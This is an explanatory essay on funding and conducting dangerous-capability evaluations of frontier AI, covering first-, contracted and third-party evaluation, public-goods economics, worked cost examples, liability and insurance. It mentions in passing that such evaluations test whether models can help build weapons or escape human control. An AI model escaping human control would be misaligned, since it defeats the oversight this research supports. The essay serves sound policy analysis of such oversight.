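# Who should fund and conduct research into dangerous AI capabilities, and how evaluators can be independent

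## What dangerous-capability research is and who pays for it now

Dangerous-capability research investigates whether AI models can do things that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping human control. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, use the results when deciding whether to release a model and which safeguards to add. They publish some of their findings in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Foundations, nonprofits and governments also fund or conduct this research. Nobody has settled how to divide the work or the cost. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists sustainable funding among the unsolved problems.

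A laboratory trial from the summer of 2025 shows how mixed the arrangements for funding and running this research can be. Active Site, a research nonprofit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks of tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus. Half could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, and half could use only the internet. Few people in either group finished the core tasks, and the proportions were similar. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists three funders: the Frontier Model Forum, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication, but no funder had authority over the trial's design. Staff at Anthropic,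 OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which made the models in the trial, helped design and run it.

A government institute could have paid for this trial and run it, or a law could have required each of the three developers to run a trial of its own models. METR (2026), an evaluation nonprofit with a researcher among the trial's senior authors, put the cost at $1.9 million. It suggested that AI companies could pool contributions to pay for such trials, or that government AI safety institutes could run them.

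### Four kinds of research

People often use "evaluation" for four kinds of work that differ in cost, speed and how long the results stay useful.

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, including who would attempt it, what they would lack, and at which step an AI model could supply it. In biology, experts look for bottlenecks, the abilities nobody could develop a weapon without, and test designers then target those. Active Site's trial addressed a single threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. METR names another, in which AI helps a team of experts design new chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This one is harder to study because expert teams are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for something nobody has done before.

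Test methods turn a threat model into something a researcher can score. They include question sets, simulated tasks, scoring rules and the software that runs them. METR reports that one biology question set, LAB-Bench, cost $2.9 million and that another, the Virology Capabilities Test, cost an estimated $0.4 million. Researchers can reuse a question set on every new model, but once models pass it easily, it can no longer help to rule out risk. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities. A high score does not establish that a model is dangerous, either. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a test of pathogen knowledge may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.

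Studies with human participants measure what people achieve with a model's help. These studies are slow. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Most of the cost is fixed, though, so it is easy to give participants another model once they are in the laboratory. The findings become outdated as models and their users change. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the result as a snapshot of mid-2025 and calls for regular repeats.

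Model-specific evaluations apply such methods to one model, or to one version of it, often in the last days before release. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with its Astra model before the public release, but SecureBio got four. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that a finding about one version of a model needs to be reassessed once the developer deploys an updated version. Money spent on a model-specific evaluation therefore buys knowledge mostly about that model, while a threat model or question set can serve many developers and governments at once.

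### First-party, contracted and third-party evaluation

In first-party evaluation, the developer's own staff test the model. They know the system best and have the fullest access to it. In contracted evaluation, the developer hires outsiders for work its own staff lack the expertise or time to do, such as when biosecurity specialists build a tailored test for internal use. In third-party evaluation, an organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer tests the model or reviews the developer's safety evidence.

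Industry usage is looser than this. The Frontier Model Forum counts three functions as third-party assessment. Confirmation means checking the developer's work, by rerunning its tests or following the reasoning from results to conclusions. Robustness means applying the assessor's own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. Supplementation means adding expertise or capacity to the developer's internal team, which comes close to plain contracting. So readers can't tell from the words "third party" in a system card whether the outsider chose the test or only ran it for the developer.

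Developers largely decide how much outside testing takes place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of companies' published safety policies, scored OpenAI 25% for its commitment to have third parties replicate its evaluations. OpenAI's policy provides for independent evaluation of a model's capabilities if the company decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". If the company's internal Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, its options include laboratory studies like Active Site's. Kalkar and colleagues attribute this pattern to the fact that developers hold the models, data and logs that a test requires, and so largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns.

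There are also few outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives as examples four specialised private evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular) and two government agencies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most third-party evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems.

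### Public goods, private goods and secrets

Part of the argument over who should pay for this research is about whether it is a public good, which is something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A published threat model has both properties. It is as useful to the last government or developer that reads it as to the first, and it is hard to keep others from reading it.

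A private good has neither property. When a virologist spends an hour testing one company's model, no other company gets that hour, and the virologist can refuse anyone who does not pay. Laboratory space and computing time are also private goods, so even research whose findings are a public good uses inputs that somebody has to buy.

Secret knowledge falls between public and private goods. A developer's unpublished test result would be just as informative if a rival also read it, but the developer can keep the rival from reading it. The same finding can therefore be a public good or a company secret, depending on whether its owner publishes it. A developer may withhold a detailed result to keep a commercial advantage, or because it may help someone do harm, a risk known as an information hazard.

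Private money can fund a public good. Foundations and an industry body funded the work of Hong and colleagues, who published their results and put their analysis code online, where developers that contributed nothing can use them. This example doesn't show whether private donors will fund enough of this research.

### Paying, doing and choosing

Who pays for the research, who conducts it and who chooses the evaluator are separate decisions. In public provision, the state pays and either has a public body do the work (public production) or contracts it out (public financing only). *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a policy paper from the Oxford Martin School, describes four approaches to developing evaluations along these lines: a government develops them itself, a government works with a contractor, a third party develops them on a grant, or an AI company develops its own.

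Whoever pays for an evaluation does not always choose the evaluator. In British financial regulation, as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the Financial Conduct Authority can require a firm to undergo an independent review. The firm always pays, but sometimes the authority appoints the reviewer and sometimes the firm does. A reviewer whom the authority appoints has less reason to please the firm. In US drug regulation, pharmaceutical companies pay fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials, and a public agency makes the decision. The table sets out the main arrangements for AI.

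| Arrangement | Who pays | Who does the work | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests its own model | Developer | Developer's staff | Developer |
| Developer hires an outside firm | Developer | Outside firm | Developer |
| Foundation gives a grant | Foundation | Nonprofit or university | Foundation, though the developer may control access to the model |
| Government institute tests models | State | Public employees | State |
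| Government hires a contractor | State | Private contractor | State |
| Pooled fund, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | Developers, through compulsory fees | Qualified private evaluators | A fund administrator in whose governance neither developers nor evaluators have a role |

An evaluator with its own money and methods still needs a model to test and computers to run it on. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, data, funding and model access the test depends on. It examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that evaluators who designed a test without controlling these resources were at most partly independent. The sample is small, and the result follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which requires the ability to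 repeat and sustain tests. The paper's distinction between grants and credits is still useful. It counts a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, but free credits from a technology provider as only partly so, because the provider can withdraw them.

### A map of the current funding

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), attempts to map who currently pays. It covers all 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, and matches each one to the organisation that did it and to that organisation's funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally, which leaves roughly 166 done by others, or about two per system card.

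The same outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some are paid by developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders. In one analysis, this concentration was significantly higher than a chance allocation of funding would produce. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result does not show that the concentration is harmful. A new field with a few dozen organisations would probably have few funders under any arrangement.

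Funding for this research comes from a mix of sources. Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, invited proposals for research on capability evaluations, arguing that promises to pause or add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold are only as reliable as the tests behind them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds benchmarks, lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union's AI Office among the organisations it has worked for. Its work for OpenAI included developing FrontierMath, a mathematics test it has also used to evaluate a Google DeepMind system.

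The map covers only what companies, evaluators and funders disclose. Developers write the system cards, so the map leaves out any test that a developer omits or a government keeps confidential, and it includes an outside study such as Active Site's only if a card cites it. Funding records are also incomplete, since Epoch AI says it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Some support is not monetary. According to NPR, METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, but has disclosed that it does not pay for all the computing power it uses on the companies' products and that this access gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

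Including unreported internal tests would raise the 68%, and including unreported outside tests would lower it. The financial ties on the map are a minimum, because further disclosure could only add to them. The 68% is also a share of the number of tests, so an afternoon's run of a question set counts as much as an eight-week trial. That makes it a poor guide to how the money is split between developers and outsiders.

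There are three main proposals for who should fund and conduct dangerous-capability research. One would have governments provide it with public money. Another would require each developer to do or pay for research on its own models. The third would require developers to pay into a common fund, outside their control, that hires private evaluators. Supporters of these proposals disagree about how much of the knowledge can be shared, whether the source of payment changes what evaluators report, what evaluators may see and publish, and what public bodies have delivered so far.

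## The case for public provision

Supporters of public provision point out that knowledge about dangerous capabilities helps many people who did not pay for it. A company compares the cost of a study with only its own gains, so it turns down some studies that would be worth their cost to society as a whole. A government can count everyone's gains and tax the people who share in them. Economists developed this argument for scientific research in the 1950s and 1960s, and writers on AI have since borrowed it.

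The argument for publicly funding science is older than the economic theory that supports it. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run the United States' wartime research programme, urged the federal government to keep funding science in peacetime. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank, traces his reasoning to Francis Bacon, who argued in 1605 that applied science depends on pure science and that no individual can capture the full benefits of pure science.

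### When a public good is worth its cost

The economist Paul Samuelson gave the modern rule in a 1954 paper, *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*, which put into mathematics a theory that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had developed over the previous 75 years. People who buy bread can each buy a different amount, and each stops when another loaf is worth no more to them than its price. With a public good, everyone gets the same amount. The value of one more unit is therefore the sum of what it is worth to each person, and the efficient amount is the one at which that sum equals the cost of one more unit:

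MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

MB₁ is the first person's marginal benefit, meaning what one more unit is worth to them, and so on for all n people. MC is the marginal cost.

This rule applies to how large a study should be as well as whether to do it. Adding fifty participants to a laboratory trial like Active Site's makes sense if the cost is less than the total value of the extra precision to all the developers, governments and members of the public who would rely on the result. A developer deciding alone weighs the same cost against only the value to itself.

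Samuelson's rule does not provide a way to find out what the benefits are. A developer has a reason to understate how much it values a study if it expects to be charged in proportion to that value, and to overstate it if it expects to get the study free.

### Why companies buy too little knowledge

Richard Nelson applied this kind of reasoning to research in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A profit-seeking laboratory spends on research until another dollar would bring the company only a dollar. If the research also benefits outsiders, that last dollar brings society more than a dollar, and society would gain if somebody spent more. Nelson therefore took any basic research by companies as evidence that total spending was too low, provided that public laboratories could do the work at no greater cost. He conceded that he could not prove this conclusively, because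 research is not a uniform product and its costs are hard to compare.

Developers conduct most of the evaluations cited in their system cards. By Nelson's reasoning, this suggests that the research is worth doing, but not that developers do enough of it.

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) attributes the shortfall to three features of knowledge. Research is risky because nobody can predict what it will find, and companies cannot easily insure against failure because insurance would weaken their efforts to succeed. Knowledge is also hard to own, since a buyer can copy it and pass it on, staff take it with them when they change jobs, and using it tends to reveal it. Finally, existing knowledge costs almost nothing to transmit, so its ideal price is close to zero, but at that price nobody would recover the cost of the research.

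Arrow also described a paradox in selling information. Buyers cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. An evaluator who has found a new way for a model to help a novice grow a virus would have to disclose most of the finding to convince a developer that it is worth buying.

Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, whose results mainly feed other research. His example was a discovery that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge everyone who uses the metal in a furnace, but it would be much harder to charge an inventor who learns of the discovery, tests related metals and finds a better one. Threat models and test methods resemble basic research because people use them to design further tests. If Arrow is right, private funders will neglect them more than model-specific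 evaluations, which answer a particular developer's question about its own product.

The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) makes the same point in terms of returns. When a discovery spills over to other firms, it raises society's return on the research but not the discovering firm's.

Arrow and Nelson were writing about knowledge that can make money. A finding that a model is dangerous may instead lead the developer to delay a release or pay for an expensive safeguard, so the private return on the research could be negative. Developers also have reasons to want to know about dangers, including that an accident would damage their reputation and legal position. Either way, the developer's gain excludes most of the public's benefit from avoiding the harm.

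Secrecy lets a company keep the value of its research, but Arrow pointed out that it creates another kind of waste. To the extent that secrecy works, others use the knowledge too little or pay to discover it again. He concluded that efficient funding of research would have to come from "government or some other agency not governed by profit-and-loss criteria".

### A worked example

Suppose a study of how novices might misuse AI costs 10 units. Its results would be worth 4 to each of five developers, because each could design better safeguards, and 30 to the public, because an attack would become less likely. The total value would be 50.

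No developer will pay 10 for a study worth 4 to it, so nobody does the study. If one body does it and shares the results with everyone, the total value is 50 and the cost is 10, so the net benefit is 40. Suppose instead that the law requires each of the five developers to do the study itself, and they all keep their results secret. Each learns what it would have learned from the shared study, and the public is equally well protected, so the total value is still 50. But the five studies together cost 50, so the net benefit is 0.

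Public funding usually costs society more than the tax money collected, because most taxes distort behaviour. A tax on wages, for instance, leads some people to work less. Bergstrom (1993), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis and Distortionary Taxes*, states Samuelson's rule on the condition that taxes cause no such distortion. Economists disagree about how large a correction to make for the distortion, and some would make none. If each unit of public spending causes an extra loss of 0.3, the study costs 13 rather than 10 and the net benefit falls to 37.

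| Arrangement | Total cost | Total value | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every developer must do its own study, unshared | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Taxpayers finance one shared study | 13 | 50 | 37 |
| Developers must jointly pay for one shared study | 10 | 50 | 40 |

The tax correction makes little difference to the comparison between the publicly financed study and separate studies, because the extra loss would have to reach 4 per unit spent before the public study did no better. It matters more in the comparison with a compulsory study that developers pay for jointly, which comes out slightly ahead after the correction. That advantage would shrink if the charge on developers had side effects or collection costs of its own.

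The developers might also cooperate without compulsion. Each of the five values the study at 4, so if each paid 2, each would gain 2. But a developer that stayed out while the other four went ahead would gain 4. Those four would still gain if they paid 2.5 each, as would three paying about 3.3 each. Two would have to pay 5 each, more than the study is worth to them, so the arrangement would collapse. Voluntary cooperation is fragile but possible, and the Frontier Model Forum's part-funding of the Active Site trial is a real example.

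Even a stable club of developers would count only its members' gains. Suppose that doubling the size of the study would cost another 10, and would be worth 1 more to each of the five developers and 15 more to the public. The expansion would be worth 20 to society, but the developers would refuse to fund it because they would gain only 5. A government that answered to the public would have a reason to pay for the larger study.

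The example supports collective financing and open results. It does not show that a government must do the research or that taxpayers must pay for it, since a compulsory joint study reaches 40 without either. A government could also raise the money and hire a university or a private firm to do the work. Nelson (2006) argues in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* that deciding what should be public about research requires asking separately who funds it, who does it and on what terms.

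In his 1959 paper, he argued that universities and public laboratories are generally better places for basic research than company laboratories, because they are much more used to making their findings fully public. In the example, sharing accounts for the whole difference between 40 and 0, so an institution that publishes by habit is worth more than one that publishes only under pressure. This favours universities and nonprofits as much as government laboratories.

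The result also depends on the five studies being duplicates. If each developer were testing a different model, the five tests would produce different findings, and doing only one would leave four models untested. How much dangerous-capability research can be shared is a separate question.

### How one study can serve many countries

Public goods differ in how separate contributions add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished cases in which the total depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort or on the largest. If n countries make efforts x₁ to xₙ, the amount of the public good, X, is one of these:

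- Aggregate effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, …, xₙ
- Best shot: X = the largest of x₁, …, xₙ

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this classification to AI. The paper brings together researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several Chinese and European institutions. It compares the joint development of safety standards to the phasing out of chlorofluorocarbons, which needed many countries to take part. It treats basic safety monitoring as a weakest-link problem, like disease surveillance, because unsafe development anywhere could put everyone at risk. Its best-shot examples are technical breakthroughs, such as better methods for proving mathematically that a system behaves as intended.

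A threat model is close to a best-shot good. Once one team has worked out where novices fail in the laboratory, a less accurate account from another team adds little, and every government can use the better one. It makes sense to put money and scarce experts into a few strong attempts and share the results, as Blomquist and colleagues suggest for best-shot problems generally. The fit is imperfect because research findings can be wrong, so some repetition is useful to check whether the first result was a fluke.

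Testing individual models is closer to a weakest-link problem. If four developers test their models thoroughly and a fifth releases a dangerous one untested, the first four developers' tests do not prevent the harm. A single excellent institute could supply the world with testing methods, but somebody would still have to apply them to each model.

The best-shot pattern also gives countries a reason to wait for one another. Suppose the public's benefit of 30 in the earlier example is split evenly among ten countries. Each gains 3, so none would pay 10 for the study, for the same reason that no developer would. If one large country instead receives 12 of the 30, it will pay for the study alone and the other nine will get it free. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for an actor in this position, and they think leading AI states could play that role.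 But the large country would choose the size of the study based on its own share of the benefit, so the world would still get too little research.

Rivalry makes this worse because, as Blomquist and colleagues point out, a state may hesitate to spend on safety if it fears that a competitor will spend the same amount on offensive AI or economic advantage. Some safety research also improves the systems it examines, which gives a state another reason to keep it to itself. They think testing protocols can mostly be separated from such improvements, but evaluation methods that need sophisticated AI reasoning cannot.

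Their paper argues from the theory and from comparisons with other fields, without recommending a particular policy or measuring how far short current spending falls. Nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with national or local rules, often after accidents, and became international later. On that precedent, a government need not wait for a treaty before funding dangerous-capability research, even though some of the benefit will go abroad.

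### Why AI tests may be underfunded

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, derive the shortfall formally for benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that people use to compare models. Let I be spending on a benchmark and B its validity, meaning how accurately its scores reflect what models can do. V(B) is the value of that validity to society, and C(I) is the cost. Someone who wanted the best outcome for society would maximise V(B) − C(I), and would go on spending until the extra value equalled the extra cost:

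V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

A private producer receives only a fraction of the value, α, which lies between 0 and 1. It maximises αV(B) − C(I) and stops when:

α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)

The left side is now smaller at every level of spending. If each improvement in validity is worth less than the one before, and each further unit of investment costs more, the private producer invests less.

In the five-developer example, α would be 0.08 for one developer (4 out of 50) and 0.4 for all five together. The size of the shortfall depends on how value and cost change with spending. For example, if value rose with the square root of spending and cost rose in proportion to spending, a producer with an α of 0.4 would spend only 16% of the efficient amount.

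The proof is correct, but its conclusion depends mostly on the assumption that α is below 1. Esposito and Zhang don't estimate α for any benchmark, and they list its value among the open questions. They also assume that a private producer cares only about its share of the value, whereas foundations already pay for some of this research because they care about the public benefit. The proposition gives a reason to expect underinvestment, but a finance ministry can't use it to work out how much to spend.

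Their account of how benchmarks lose their usefulness is more directly relevant to public budgets. A question can't distinguish between models if they all answer it correctly or all fail it. The useful questions are near the limit of what current models can do, and that limit keeps rising. Training data may also contain the questions, in which case a good score may reflect memorization. A government that funded a benchmark would therefore have to keep paying for replacements, which require increasingly rare expertise.

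For evidence of this scarcity, Esposito and Zhang use pay data on more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a platform that recruits experts to train and evaluate AI systems. In law, medicine, engineering and finance, the experts earned more per hour on the platform, on average, than in their main jobs, by about 15 to 25% overall. The premium for routine tasks was close to zero. After allowing for profession, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. This supports the claim that experts who can write hard questions are scarce. It also suggests a difficulty for public provision, because if few people can do the work, part of any new public money will go into higher pay before it produces more tests.

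Esposito and Zhang recommend publicly funded evaluation institutes modelled on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The institutes would have legal protection from the companies whose models they assess, and would publish their procedures but keep current test questions secret. Esposito and Zhang also complain that companies now tackle the same evaluation problems separately, at great total cost. This is the waste shown in the five-study row of the table.

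Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about what happens when testing falls short. They place danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. A model has a true level of danger, yₜ, and testers report the highest level that any of their tests detects. They can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it. The sensitivity r(u) is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level u. The probability that the testers report a level no higher than y is then:

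F(y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

Total sensitivity between y and the true level therefore determines the chance that testers miss the danger. If sensitivity is constant across that range, doubling it squares that chance, for example from 10% to 1%.

Bova and colleagues simulate a case in which policymakers want to know when models pass danger level 5, and danger rises by one level per period. A weak testing programme misses the crossing in just under 10% of cases and otherwise detects it 1.5 periods late on average. A programme with four times the sensitivity detects it half a period late. If nobody has built good tests for anything above level 6, the weak programme misses the crossing in 40% of cases. If the threshold itself lies in the poorly tested range, both programmes miss it more than 80% of the time.

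Bova and colleagues expect competition to produce this kind of gap. Drawing on earlier models of technology races, they assume that developers cut spending on new tests as the rewards for an early release grow. The early tests stay accurate for a while, so the danger appears well understood. Then AI models outgrow the tests, and estimates of the danger suddenly fall far below its actual level. Starting late also costs more, because the same chance of detection then requires more investment in less time. They advise splitting a fixed budget between tests near the level AI models have already reached and tests for much more severe dangers.

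Bova and colleagues chose the model's numbers for illustration and have not fitted it to any real evaluation programme. They acknowledge that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. For example, the model excludes false alarms, which real tests produce. In the model, steady spending by a company, a foundation or a government would improve detection equally. The model therefore supports public funding only if competing companies will not keep up the spending themselves, which they assume but do not demonstrate.

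### Can governments choose good projects?

Critics of public provision reply that a market failure does not make the government competent. Officials may lack the expertise to recognise a good study, and they do not lose their own money when they choose a bad one. Nelson himself has come to think that explaining public research only as a response to market failure is one-sided. In his view, we can infer little about how universities or public agencies do something from the fact that companies do it badly.

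Arrow also saw that without prices, a government has no ready guide to how much research to buy. He suggested looking at past returns and spending more when they were high, though he called the calculation formidable. The calculation is even harder for research into hazards, where the main return is an attack or accident that did not happen.

Governments must also choose which projects to fund, and Arrow cited an argument by Charles Hitch, his colleague at the RAND Corporation, that they avoid risky research and centralise too much. Hitch's published comment on Arrow's paper gives an example from military aircraft. Before the Second World War, companies built prototypes with their own money, the US Army Air Corps flew them, and the winner received a production contract. By the early 1960s the Air Force was choosing between drawings. Companies tended to exaggerate what their designs would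 do, the Air Force tended to favour the most optimistic proposals, and the winner then faced no competition.

A government could make the same mistake with AI by giving one large contract to the most confident bidder. Hitch reported that the Air Force had changed its method because developing an aircraft or missile had come to cost $0.5 billion to $2 billion, but the Active Site trial and the Virology Capabilities Test each cost less than $2 million. At those prices, a government can pay several teams to try different approaches to the same problem, compare the results, and expand what works. Arrow recommended this kind of variety for the early stages of research, when nobody knows which line of work will succeed. He also suggested contracting with individuals as well as firms, and making payment depend partly on success.

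Evidence from other fields gives the objection only partial support. *A Science Funding Contrarian*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, accepts part of Terence Kealey's case against public science funding, but points to enormous payoffs from publicly funded research in American agriculture and to drug companies' reliance on publicly funded biology. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) takes several theoretical objections to public research funding seriously, but concludes that the evidence still supports a general presumption in its favour. However, farmers and drug companies could show which findings were useful by what they bought. Research into AI hazards has fewer such signals, so success in agriculture is only weak evidence that governments will choose well here. The record of the AI institutes, examined in a later section, is better evidence.

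The objection about incentives is harder to answer than the one about skill. A government can hire experts, but it may also want its own country's AI companies to succeed, and so would not welcome a finding that their models are dangerous. Spreading the money among several institutions and requiring them to publish what they safely can would make it harder for one ministry to suppress a result, although the government could still cut the budget.

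### Should taxpayers pay for risks that companies create?

The other common objection is that public provision unfairly subsidizes AI companies. On this view, the companies should pay to find out whether their models are dangerous, because they build the models and earn the revenue.

This objection is partly right. In the earlier example, taxpayers who finance the shared study bear a cost of 13 and receive 30, so they end up 17 better off than they would be without it. The five developers receive 20 and pay nothing. If the developers paid the cost of 10 instead, they would still gain 10 between them, and the public would keep its full 30.

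Charging developers may also improve their decisions. If a new product needs expensive research to establish that it is safe, that expense is part of the product's true cost, and a developer that doesn't bear it will find risky products more attractive than they should be. Blomquist and colleagues raise the related worry that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute the responsibility of the leading developers. But they also warn that companies that must share their safety advances while paying the development costs may invest less in them.

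Supporters of public provision can accept much of this without giving up their position. A government can do the research and recover the cost through fees, as the US drug regulator does when it charges companies to review their trials. It can also pay for threat models, test methods and studies with human participants, while leaving each developer to pay for tests of its own models and meet any duties it already has.

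Some of this research has no suitable party to charge for it. Work on a threat may be most useful years before any company has a model that could carry it out. A government may also need to study models from foreign developers, which it cannot easily charge. Blomquist and colleagues note that these developers can move to places with lighter rules.

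## The case for making each developer do and pay for its own research

A per-firm mandate would require every frontier developer to research the dangers of its own models and pay for the work, whether its own staff or outsiders do it. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed duties of this kind in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), when they did not think any model yet had severely dangerous capabilities. Developers would assess a model before releasing it, have outside experts examine it, and use the results to decide whether and how to release it. They would repeat the assessment if important new information emerged after release. Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to provide enough protection.

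The most common argument for a mandate is that fairness requires whoever profits from a model, rather than taxpayers, to pay for studying its risks. The people who might die in an attack have no say in whether a company trains the model. The principle is less clear when several parties contribute to the harm, since a terrorist who misuses a model is more to blame than the company that trained it. But terrorists will not fund safety research, and the developer created the opportunity for misuse by training the model.

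Developers are also in the best position to do much of the work. They have a model months before anyone else, can test it during training, and can examine versions without safeguards. Outsiders may get only a few days, as SecureBio did with Astra. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) emphasises that information about a risk is valuable only if it arrives before the decisions it could change, so early findings are more useful. A developer that discovers a danger halfway through training can still change the training data, but one that discovers it the day before launch can do little except add filters or postpone.

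Finally, a developer that pays for the research will consider the cost when deciding what to build. Suppose a model would be worth 4 units to its developer and users together, but researching and managing its dangers would cost 7. Building it would leave society 3 worse off. A developer that must pay all 7 will drop the project, but if taxpayers cover 5, the developer will pay only 2 and go ahead.

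Fairness and accurate pricing are reasons for the developer to pay for the research, and a government could satisfy both by testing the models itself and billing developers. The only reasons for the developer to do the research itself are its knowledge and early access to the models. None of these arguments supports letting the developer choose the outsiders who check the results.

### Why a company may prefer not to know

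If developers had to compensate everyone their models harmed, they might do enough research without a mandate. Under this rule, called strict liability, whoever causes harm pays for it, however careful they were. The economist Steven Shavell analysed its effect on research in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's summary, he found that strict liability leads people to gather as much information and take as much care as would be best for society. This is because one party bears the costs of the research, the precautions and the harm, so it minimises society's total cost when it minimises its own.

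Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability, which will cause harm of 300 if the developer releases the model without safeguards. The safeguards cost 20 and prevent all the harm. A test for the capability costs 5 and is always right.

A developer that must pay for all the harm its model causes will test the model before release, because that is the cheapest option. Releasing the model with no test and no safeguards has an expected cost of 30, from a 10% chance of 300 in harm. Adding safeguards without testing costs 20. If the developer tests first, it pays 5 for the test and needs the safeguards only one time in ten, so its expected cost is 5 + 10% × 20 = 7.

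Now suppose the developer can lose at most 40, because that is all it owns. If it does nothing, its expected cost is 4, which is 10% of 40. Testing still has an expected cost of 7. The developer therefore does not test, and other people bear an expected loss of 26.

This developer would add the safeguards if it knew about the danger, because paying 20 is better than losing 40. But it doesn't find it worthwhile to test for it. A law that required only the test would therefore lead it to add the safeguards. The developer would be 3 worse off and everyone else 26 better off. If the developer had less than 20 to lose, it would ignore even a known danger, and the law would have to require the safeguards too.

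Liability can lead a developer to test even if it doesn't cover the full harm. In this example, a developer with more than 70 to lose would test voluntarily, since 10% of 70 is 7. The largest AI companies have far more to lose than a start-up. But a pandemic could cost more than any company is worth, and victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used, or that a model made any difference. A developer that could pay the full 300 but expected victims to win compensation only one time in ten would face an expected cost of 3 if it didn't test, so it wouldn't test either.

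*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four considerations that determine whether liability or regulation is likely to do better: whether companies or the authorities know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm in full, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run. For dangerous AI capabilities, some of these favour liability and others favour regulation. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours leaving the decisions to them and making them liable for the results. But the harm could be too large for a developer to pay for in full, and it is difficult to trace, so victims might not sue. Both of these favour regulation. Running costs favour liability where accidents are rare, because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas inspectors work all the time.

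In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount. Regulators don't know enough to set the right standard, and companies that might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages take too little care. Requiring developers to do research could help with both problems, because officials wouldn't need to know in advance how dangerous a model is, and the requirement would apply even to developers with little to fear from the courts.

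The case for relying on liability alone is weaker still if strict liability doesn't apply. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) writes that courts generally impose it only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. He thinks the second condition is a mistake because it exempts common activities, however dangerous. Unless courts or legislators change that condition, developers could argue that they are exempt from strict liability because providing a widely used AI model is a common activity.

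Insurance, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle added to Shavell's 1992 analysis, can also weaken the incentive to learn. A company that doesn't know whether its product is safe can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it investigates and finds a danger, it faces higher costs. A company that dislikes uncertainty may therefore prefer to insure without investigating, even when information is free, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume. They find that information can have negative value to an insured company under both strict liability and negligence. Their analysis does not apply to penalties that nobody can insure against, such as a ban on selling the product. A regulator that can block a release therefore has a kind of leverage that someone suing for damages does not.

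### Duties that depend on what a company knows

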